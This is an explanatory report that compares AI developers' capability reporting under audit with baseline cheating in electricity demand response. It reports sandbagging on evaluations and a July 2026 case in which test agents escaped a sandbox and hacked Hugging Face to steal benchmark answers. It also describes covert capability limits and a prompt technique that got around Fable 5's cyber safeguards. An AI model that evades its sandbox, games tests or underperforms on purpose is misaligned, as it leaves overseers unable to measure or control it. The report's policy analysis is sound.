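# Truthful reporting by AI developers under audit: lessons from electricity demand response

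## Two reporting problems and the ideas needed to compare them

Demand response programs pay or charge electricity customers so that they change their consumption when the grid needs it. In programs that pay, a customer earns money for using less power than it otherwise would have, and only the customer has a good idea of how much that would have been. AI developers have a similar information advantage. A regulator that wants to know what a new model can do, or how much computing power went into training it, depends heavily on what the developer says. Both the customer and the developer know something that another party must act on, and both can profit by misreporting it.

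Economists and engineers have studied the electricity version extensively. Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih (2023), in *Applications of mechanism design in market-based demand-side management*, classified more than a hundred proposed schemes. Hardly any published work applies such schemes to AI, so a claim about whether one would work on a developer is usually an inference from two separate literatures.

### How demand response works

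Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment because power is hard to store. A grid operator keeps them matched across a region. On a hot afternoon, when air conditioners push demand up, the operator can buy more generation or pay people to use less, which is called demand response. When demand response is the cheaper option, it can lower prices and make the grid more reliable, according to Justia's *Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm’n v. Elec. Power Supply Ass’n* (2016), a summary of a US Supreme Court case. The Court upheld a rule that required market operators to pay the same price for saving energy as for producing it, as long as the accepted bids saved consumers money.

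In 2024, the seven US wholesale electricity markets had 33,272 megawatts of demand response available, enough to meet about 6.5% of peak demand, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC oversees most of these markets, but not the one in Texas. When a heat wave brought near-record demand to the Mid-Atlantic and the Northeast in June 2025, some operators called on their demand-response customers.

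A factory can deal with the electricity market directly, but a household is too small and has to go through an aggregator. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which the aggregator recruits customers, promises the local utility a certain reduction in demand at short notice, and passes on part of the utility's payment to the customers who cut back. The period in which customers have to cut back is called an event. Under the definitions in the *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Survey on Demand Response, Time-Based Rate Programs/Tariffs* (2006), the programme's sponsor generally announces an event before it begins and may call only a limited number each year.

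An advanced meter records consumption at least hourly. FERC reports that 128.4 million of the 167.2 million meters in the United States were advanced meters at the end of 2023, so for most customers, consumption during an event is recorded. But the payment is for a reduction, and calculating a reduction also requires the amount the customer would have consumed without the event, which no meter can record. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) calls this amount "expected consumption" and defines demand response as a reduction from it. The more common name is the baseline.

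Suppose a bakery would have used 100 kilowatt-hours between four and five o'clock, which is its baseline, and cuts back to 70. At 50 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, it has earned $15. If the programme estimates the baseline at 130, the bakery collects $30 for the same effort, and the meter reading of 70 is consistent with either baseline. Muthirayan and colleagues point out that a household can also be paid without making any effort, if it is away on holiday during an event. Programmes commonly estimate baselines from a customer's past consumption, and some customers have inflated theirs on purpose.

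The utility can avoid this difficulty by charging customers more for the scarce hour, because each customer then pays for metered use and nobody needs a baseline. According to Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih, the drawback is that such prices don't account for individual customers' preferences, which can limit how much customers respond.

### What an AI developer knows

A developer is a company that trains AI models. Before releasing a model, it usually runs capability tests, which are sets of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with a rule for scoring the results. A capability report is the developer's statement of what the model can do, supported by those results. Training compute, another quantity of interest, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An auditor is an outside organisation that checks the developer's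 statements. The regulator is the public body that sets the reporting rules and decides the consequences of a report.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that developers keep datasets, model architectures, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training procedures private, and that trade-secret protection often hinders disclosure. They study a regulator with only black-box access, which can give the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it. The regulator also sees the model's behaviour on only a finite set of test items, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

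Another problem is sandbagging, which *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) defines as deliberate suppression of capability on evaluations. If models can do this, rules that rest on test scores may be based on systematic underestimates of what the models can do. A developer might arrange the underperformance, or the model might underperform without anyone at the company intending it. Demand response has no equivalent of the second case, because a customer's appliances do not change their consumption to influence the baseline.

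### Types, mechanisms and honest answers

Economists call the study of problems like these mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into decisions and payments. The messages could be bids in an auction, answers to a questionnaire, or a choice of electricity contract. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. The definitions here follow Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih's review.

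Each participant *i* has a type θᵢ, which is its private information. In the model of Muthirayan and colleagues, a customer's type consists of two numbers, its baseline and the value it gets from each kilowatt-hour up to that baseline. The mechanism gives the participant an allocation qᵢ (for example, an amount of electricity) and charges it a payment tᵢ, which is negative if the participant receives money. A participant of type θᵢ values the allocation at uᵢ(qᵢ, θᵢ), so its net benefit is uᵢ(qᵢ, θᵢ) − tᵢ.

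A direct mechanism asks participants to report their whole type. An indirect mechanism learns about types from choices, such as bids, purchases or picks from a menu, and often does so over several rounds. Asking directly is simpler but invites lies, and this is why designers want incentive compatibility, the property that no participant gains by reporting falsely. The review writes it as

uᵢ(qᵢ, θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(qᵢ, θ) for every participant *i*,

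where θ is a false report. In words: what a participant gets by reporting its true type is never less than what it gets by reporting some other type. The notation is loose. It has the same allocation on both sides, although a lie pays precisely by changing the allocation or the payment, and the payment does not appear. It also leaves open what the other participants are doing, and here the literature has two versions.

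Write Uᵢ(r, s) for what participant *i*, given its true type, ends up with after payments when it reports r and the others report s. The dominant-strategy version requires

Uᵢ(θᵢ, s) ≥ Uᵢ(θ, s) for every false report θ and every s,

so honesty is best whatever the others say. The on-average version, which economists call Bayesian, requires only that honesty give the higher expected payoff, where the participant averages over the types the others might have and assumes that they report honestly.

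A standard example of the dominant-strategy kind is the Clarke–Groves mechanism, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) illustrates with a community deciding whether to build a bridge. Everyone reports what the bridge is worth to them, and the community builds it if the total exceeds the cost. If it is built, each person pays the cost minus the sum of everybody else's reports. If the bridge costs 100 and the others report 70 between them, Anna pays 30 if it is built, whatever she reports, so her report affects only whether it is built. If the bridge is worth 40 to her, an honest report gets it built and leaves her 10 better off. If it is worth 20, an honest report stops it, and exaggerating enough to get it built would make her pay 10 more than it is worth to her.

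These payments can fall short of the bridge's cost. If the three residents value the bridge at 40, 35 and 35, they pay 30, 25 and 25, which leaves the builder 20 short. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer can balance the budget if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average. Under their scheme, though, some people would rather not take part once they know their own type.

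That last complaint concerns the participation constraint, also called individual rationality. Joining must leave a participant no worse off than staying out:

uᵢ(qᵢ, θᵢ) ≥ 0 for every participant *i*.

Here uᵢ has to include the payment, and the zero on the right-hand side means we assume that staying out brings neither gain nor loss. That seems about right for a household, which can decline the programme and go on buying power as before. But a developer that stays out of an audit scheme might keep its secrets and lose some customers, or lose access to a whole market. The right-hand side should then be the value of staying out to that developer, which could also be private information.

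Finally, a mechanism is efficient if its allocation maximises the sum of the participants' utilities, Σ uᵢ(qᵢ, θᵢ). This is a reasonable goal for an electricity programme, but it fits AI less well. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt send no messages to the mechanism, so the sum leaves out their utilities unless a regulator adds them.

These properties can conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) illustrates this with the sale of a piano. Erika owns it, Peter may want it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a higher price on the rest. Peter has a similar reason to bid low. If both values are equally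 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with bids linear in those values, they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4, so they miss smaller gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when participation is voluntary, no incentive-compatible direct mechanism makes the trade happen exactly when Peter values the piano more than Erika does.

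### The revelation principle

It may seem odd that a theorem about direct questions could rule out every possible redesign, including haggling and auctions with many rounds. The link is the revelation principle: any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of some direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a situation in which each participant's message is its best choice, given how the others behave.)

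The proof starts with an equilibrium of some mechanism, in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). In the corresponding direct mechanism, participants report their types, and a report of t has the same effect as m(t) had in the original. A participant of type t who falsely reports t′ therefore gets what it would have got by sending m(t′) in the original mechanism. Since it chose m(t) in equilibrium, m(t′) would have been no better for it. So it has no reason to lie, and truthful reporting produces the same outcome as the original equilibrium.

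The revelation principle greatly narrows a designer's search, because if no honest direct mechanism achieves a goal, no arrangement of bids and menus will either. Regulators may still have practical reasons to use an indirect mechanism. Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih note that participants may not want to hand over their private information, and that direct mechanisms require heavy communication and computation when there are many participants. Indirect mechanisms reduce these problems but are generally less efficient. A direct mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have other, worse equilibria, which the principle does not rule out.

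The proof rests on three assumptions, and AI reporting strains all of them.

Assuming that the participant knows its type is already optimistic for electricity, where consumers usually cannot forecast their own use accurately, and it is more optimistic for an AI developer. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) observe that people discover an AI system's capabilities after building it rather than specifying them beforehand. They assume that the participant in their formal model knows its own type, but that participant is the AI system, so the assumption does not cover the company that trained it.

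The step "it could have sent m(t′) before" assumes that the participant can send any report. This assumption fails when a claim requires proof that only some types can provide, as when a weak model cannot pass a hard test. The principle then needs a different form.

The inequality assumes that the designer keeps to its rules. A developer may expect the regulator to use an honest report this year to write stricter rules next year. The payoff from honesty then differs from the one in the inequality, so a mechanism that is incentive compatible on paper may not be in practice. Electricity programmes can at least write the payment rule into a contract.

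### Matching the parts

Singh and colleagues have already described AI regulation in these terms, with the regulator as the designer and the providers as the participants. A provider's type is the whole probability distribution of the evidence that tests of its service would produce. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that caps its price according to the test results. Their framework doesn't cover electricity, so the matches in the table below are an inference, with a question wherever a match is doubtful.

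The doubt about measurement matters most. A meter measures actual consumption exactly, but the payment also depends on the baseline, which it does not measure. A capability test measures the right quantity, but inexactly, and the result is too low if the developer or the model holds back. Training compute looks more like metered consumption, since it is an amount actually used.

| Part | Demand response | AI reporting |
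|---|---|---|
| Type | The customer's baseline, and what each kilowatt-hour is worth to it | The model's capabilities and its training compute. Does the developer know the capabilities? |
| Report | A stated baseline, or a bid to cut consumption | A capability report, or a figure in FLOP |
| Measuring instrument | The meter, which records actual consumption but not the baseline | Capability tests, and records of computer use. Can any test show that a capability is absent? |
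| Payment | Money for each kilowatt-hour of reduction, sometimes with penalties | Permission to release, lighter or heavier duties, fines. Can these vary as finely as a price? |
| Gain from lying | Money for a reduction that never happened, from overstating the baseline | Lighter duties from understating capabilities or compute, but more sales from overstating capabilities. Which pull is stronger? |
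| Outside option | Decline to enrol and go on buying power as before | Refuse a voluntary audit, or stay out of a market. Is there any outside option where reporting is compulsory? |

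## What AI developers must report today, and what an honest report costs them

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. The US government also has a formally voluntary scheme for early access to new models. None of these rules pays a developer for reporting honestly, the way a demand-response programme pays customers for reducing electricity use. Whether a report helps or hurts the developer depends on how customers, investors and officials react.

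### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

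A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This roughly means the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

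SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception could matter a lot because developers discover what a model can do only after building it. A company that ran mediocre tests and faithfully reported the low scores would have a decent defence. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

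New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It now uses the same revenue test as California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and the maximum penalties have been cut to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The compute threshold also matches California's, at 10²⁶ operations, and the text published by the New York State Senate counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also differs in giving its Department of Financial Services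 broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the content of the reports could change without a new statute.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much these laws leave to the developer's judgement. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. If nobody had noticed, their score would have included tasks whose answers they had stolen. This is the reverse of sandbagging, and again it could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

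OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the breach five days after Hugging Face announced it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose it. The California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach arguably meets some of these conditions, but probably not all. Usually only the developer has the information needed to decide whether an incident qualifies, and even a mandatory report requires little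 more than a date and a short summary.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A law can create a similar problem if it requires reporting only when a company carries out a risk assessment and sets no minimum standard for that assessment. The company then has a reason to do a poor assessment or none at all, which would let it avoid lying about risks by not learning of them.

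### The threat of federal pre-emption

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies have to go to court. The Justice Department has joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but that law has little to do with capability reports.

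Congress could override the state laws directly. A bipartisan House draft would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither had become law by the start of December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January.

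### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission may reject the argument, and it can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

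Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that follow it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

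The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, but the proposal did not change these dates.

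### The American "voluntary framework"

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking and other cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

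The agencies also had 60 days to design a framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

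The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the benchmark classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review. Secrecy helps the government because developers can't aim just below a threshold they don't know. But they also can't work out what they would lose by answering honestly, so they may well prefer to say as little as possible.

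### Reasons to claim more and reasons to claim less

Suppose a model's true capability is *c* and the developer reports *r*. Let M(*r*) be what the report brings in from customers and investors, D(*r*) the cost of the duties, delays and restrictions it triggers, and F(*r*, *c*) the expected cost of being caught in a lie, which is zero when *r* = *c*. Honesty is the developer's best choice if

M(*c*) − D(*c*) ≥ M(*r*) − D(*r*) − F(*r*, *c*) for every false report *r*.

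The incentive-compatibility condition from the previous section can be applied to developers by splitting the payments by source, though this application is an inference, not a published result. Suppose calling a model highly capable brings in $150 million of extra sales but also causes a delay that costs $200 million. A developer with a highly capable model then gains $50 million by calling it ordinary, before any penalty. If the delay costs only $100 million, a developer with an ordinary model gains $50 million by calling it highly capable. Economists call these opposing reasons to understate and overstate countervailing incentives. A customer whose programme pays for reductions from a baseline doesn't face this conflict, because a higher baseline always earns it more.

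The formula assumes that everyone reads the same report. A developer that can report to customers and officials separately would want to give customers a high number and officials a low one. SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments.

The market gives developers a reason to report high scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which buyers rely on benchmark scores to judge capabilities they cannot assess themselves, and funders send capital to high scorers. The simulation assumes that a developer's published score never falls, because only its best result so far counts. In the simulation, keeping test items private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant as a source of hypotheses about how incentives might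 play out, and it cannot show that any company misreported.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. That score put it in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version the public could download later ranked about 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the score itself was not false, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It seems fair to call this a documented case of misleading reporting, though it was aimed at customers rather than a regulator.

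A developer's incentive to understate its model's capability depends on what a low claim would achieve. In California and New York, it would not free the developer from its duties, because those depend on compute and revenue, but it could make the developer's risk assessment look more reassuring. In the EU, a low claim could support the argument that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. The incentive is strongest under the American framework, where a model's measured cyber capability determines whether it is covered. The government measures that capability itself, so the developer would have to make the model underperform during the test, as a misleading report would not be enough.

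There seems to be no documented case of a developer giving a regulator a falsely low capability report. The closest case is from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew covert capability limits on its model Claude Fable 5 after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An auditor who tested a secretly limited model could underestimate it. But this case shows only that a developer can make a model perform below its abilities without telling users, not that the developer deceived a regulator. The best evidence that having strong capabilities, or admitting to them, can hurt a developer is what the US government did later that month.

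### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 9, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked for weeks before the launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test the safeguards by attacking them.

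Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

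The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claims are specific enough for others to check.

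The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter dated June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was back on July 1. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Lutnick reportedly also records an agreement to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious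 activity.

Before launching GPT-5.6 on June 26, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default". Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

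An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export regulations are a strained fit for the order against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the order was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, and suggests that hostility to the company may have played a part. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also suggests that hostility may have played a part, but allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

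### Did the government penalise candour?

In Anthropic's case, the known trigger was another company's report about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had not volunteered a damaging test result, so the government did not punish it for an honest capability report. Candour may still have mattered indirectly. In April, Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had remarkable hacking abilities, and that announcement led to the June executive order. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, Fable 5's reputation probably did more to bring on the order than the demonstration did. A developer that had described the same model as unremarkable might have avoided the order. This is speculation, because the government has not published its reasons.

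The evidence that developers are penalised for candour is stronger in OpenAI's case. OpenAI disclosed capabilities to the government, which then asked it to limit the release, and sales were restricted for about twelve days. But the government reportedly acted on cybersecurity concerns like those it had about Anthropic, and it might have made the same request after reading OpenAI's public launch materials. Staying silent could also have turned out worse for OpenAI. It had just watched a competitor lose a model that customers were already using, which is much worse than a delay before launch.

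Other developers may have learned that cooperation offers limited protection, since Anthropic let the government test its safeguards before launch and still lost its models. They may also have become warier of letting outsiders look for weaknesses. Incentive compatibility assumes that participants know how the designer will respond to each report. In June, no published rule specified what would happen if a developer reported a strong model or a flawed safeguard, so no developer could have checked whether honesty was its best choice.

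The table below gives the rules as they stand in December 2026. The New York row applies from January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Threshold | Main reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | To the public: risk framework and model reports. To the Office of Emergency Services: summaries of internal-use risks, and critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
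| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | To the public: risk framework and model reports. To the Department of Financial Services: disclosure filings, and critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can designate others | To the Commission and its AI Office: notification within two weeks, serious incidents, and documentation on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
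| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark of cyber capability | To the federal government: voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None in the order; the June restrictions on Anthropic rested on export controls |

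## How electricity markets estimate baselines, and how participants have cheated

Most demand-response programmes calculate a customer's baseline without asking the customer. Muthirayan and colleagues sort the methods into averages of past consumption, regression models and control groups. Averages are the simplest and the easiest to manipulate.

### Averages of past days

California's grid operator estimates a customer's baseline with the 10-in-10 rule, which averages the customer's electricity use during the same hours as the event on the last ten weekdays without one. Some operators average only the days with the highest use. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020), PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic, uses the highest four of the last five weekdays, and New York's operator uses the highest five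 of the last ten.

Write x₁ to x₁₀ for a customer's consumption on the ten past days, *a* for its consumption during the event, and *r* for the payment per kilowatt-hour. Under the 10-in-10 rule the customer receives

*r* × max(B − *a*, 0), where B = (x₁ + … + x₁₀)/10.

Events tend to fall on unusually hot days, when customers would have used more electricity than they did on the previous ten days, so the plain average is too low. California corrects for this with a same-day adjustment, which compares the customer's consumption in the hours before the event with its average for the same hours on those ten days. If the customer used 15% more than that average, its baseline goes up by 15%. California caps the adjustment at 20% in either direction.

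Baseline errors matter even if nobody cheats. Wang and Tang cite a case study of a rebate programme in which the utility paid out at least half of its revenue because of inaccurate baselines alone. They also prove that a rational customer cuts back only if its calculated baseline exceeds a threshold. If a customer would have used 100 kilowatt-hours but has a calculated baseline of 75, it earns nothing for the first 25 it saves, so it may not cut back.

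### What it costs to inflate an average

Suppose the bakery from the first section normally uses 100 kilowatt-hours in every working hour. The programme calls a four-hour event, and the bakery cuts its use to 70 kilowatt-hours per hour. If the programme pays 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour of reduction and the baseline is accurate, the bakery earns 30 × 4 × $0.50 = $60.

Now suppose the bakery hears about the event the day before. It runs empty ovens during the three morning hours that determine the adjustment, using 120 kilowatt-hours per hour instead of 100. The adjustment raises its baseline by 20%, to 120. It then receives 50 × 4 × $0.50 = $100 for the same reduction, an overpayment of $40. If it buys power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 60 wasted kilowatt-hours cost $12, so it gains $28. Wasting more power wouldn't increase the payment, because the adjustment is capped.

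The bakery could also reach a baseline of 120 by wasting 20 kilowatt-hours in each of the four event hours on all ten past days. That would cost $160 and still bring in only $40 extra per event. But event days don't enter the average, so during a long heatwave the programme might call several events while the inflated baseline stays in place. In general, if power costs *p* per kilowatt-hour and the customer expects *n* events before the average changes, inflating all ten days pays when

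*n* × *r* > 10 × *p*.

At these prices, that means five events. Under New York's rule, the bakery would need to inflate only five of the ten days, so three events would be enough. Averaging the highest days gives honest customers a more generous baseline, but it also makes cheating cheaper.

This calculation assumes that the extra power is worthless to the bakery. Most customers get some benefit from using more, such as a cooler building. A sensible customer normally uses power until one more kilowatt-hour is worth about what it costs, so using slightly more loses it almost nothing and raises the baseline for every event whose baseline includes that day. Wang and Tang prove more generally that, under averaging methods, a rational customer uses at least as much as it naturally would on ordinary days and no more than it naturally would on event days. They mention customers who turned on all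 the lights in a stadium during the daytime to increase their chance of a large rebate.

### Regression and control groups

A regression baseline uses a statistical model that relates a customer's past consumption to variables such as temperature and the day of the week. The programme enters the conditions on the event day, and the model predicts consumption. Muthirayan and colleagues note that this can avoid some of the bias in simple averages, but that it often requires a lot of data and the models may be too simple to capture individual customers' behaviour. Regression probably does little to prevent cheating, since a customer that wastes power on ordinary days also inflates the data used to fit the model.

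A control group consists of similar customers whom the programme doesn't call on. Their consumption during the event is the estimate of what the participants would have used. Muthirayan and colleagues report that this method is more accurate than the other two and needs less historical data, but it requires additional metering, which gets expensive with many customers. Using a control group also largely removes the reason to waste power, because a customer's own past no longer sets its baseline, but it doesn't solve the problem of the household on holiday.

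Another approach is to ask customers for their baselines and penalise those who report wrongly, which the next section covers.

### The ratchet effect

Participants have a reason to distort their behaviour when it sets their future baseline. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The textbook example is a Soviet factory manager who avoided beating the production target because higher output would have raised the next year's target. Electricity customers have a reason to do the opposite and increase their consumption, because a higher baseline benefits them.

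An AI developer is in a similar position to the factory manager if reporting high capability today brings stricter duties for its next model. Suppose an honest report earns the developer $30 million more this year than an understated one, but leads the regulator to require extra tests that cost $20 million for each of the next two models. Honesty then costs the developer $10 million overall, although it would be the better choice if this were the developer's last model. This is an inference from the electricity case, and the sums are invented.

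The strength of the effect depends on who bears the stricter duties. If they fall on every developer, the honest one at least doesn't lose ground to its competitors. It also depends on whether the regulator can change the duties after reading the report. California's compute threshold is set by statute, so a report of a surprisingly strong model does not change it. Developers in New York have more reason to worry about what they reveal, because the Department of Financial Services can make rules.

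### Customers who had never signed up

Inflating a baseline requires a real customer with a meter, but in two of the largest recent enforcement cases, companies sold reductions from customers who had never agreed to provide any.

All the cases below involve capacity markets, which pay companies for being available rather than for energy saved. A company promises that its customers could cut their electricity use by a certain number of megawatts in an emergency, and it collects regular payments whether or not an emergency occurs. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in a large part of the central United States, buys this capacity in an annual auction.

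Philip Mango had set up a company called Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), an acquaintance from the demand-response business told him over lunch in January 2018 about an aggregator whose chief executive had built a tool to collect customer data from Ameren, an Illinois power company. The tool entered random account numbers on Ameren's website and collected the data that came back. Mango got a programmer friend, Todd Meinershagen, to build something similar.

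Ketchup Caddy then registered Ameren's customers with MISO without contacting any of them. MISO's rules allowed a "mock test" in place of a real test, so Meinershagen picked out hours in the data when a customer's consumption had happened to drop, and made graphs from them. Mango testified that he knew these customers would not respond if called on. The company sold 211 megawatts in the 2019 auction, 303 in 2020 and 372 in 2021.

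The case began with an anonymous tip to MISO's hotline, which MISO passed on to FERC. MISO removed the company from its market in October 2021. On December 5, 2024, FERC imposed penalties of $25 million on Ketchup Caddy and $1.5 million on Mango, and ordered Mango to give up $506,502 in profits. Meinershagen had already settled and given up $525,452. The two men made roughly $1 million between them. FERC's staff put the loss to other suppliers at $17.6 million, based on MISO's market monitor rerunning the auctions without the fictitious megawatts and finding that prices would have been higher. FERC's list of enforcement actions, which has entries up to November 2026, still shows the penalties as pending.

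Voltus was a much more substantial business, with many genuine customers. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) describes its settlement of January 6, 2025. Voltus agreed to pay a $10.9 million penalty and give up $7.1 million in revenue, and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, agreed to pay another $1 million. Both accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

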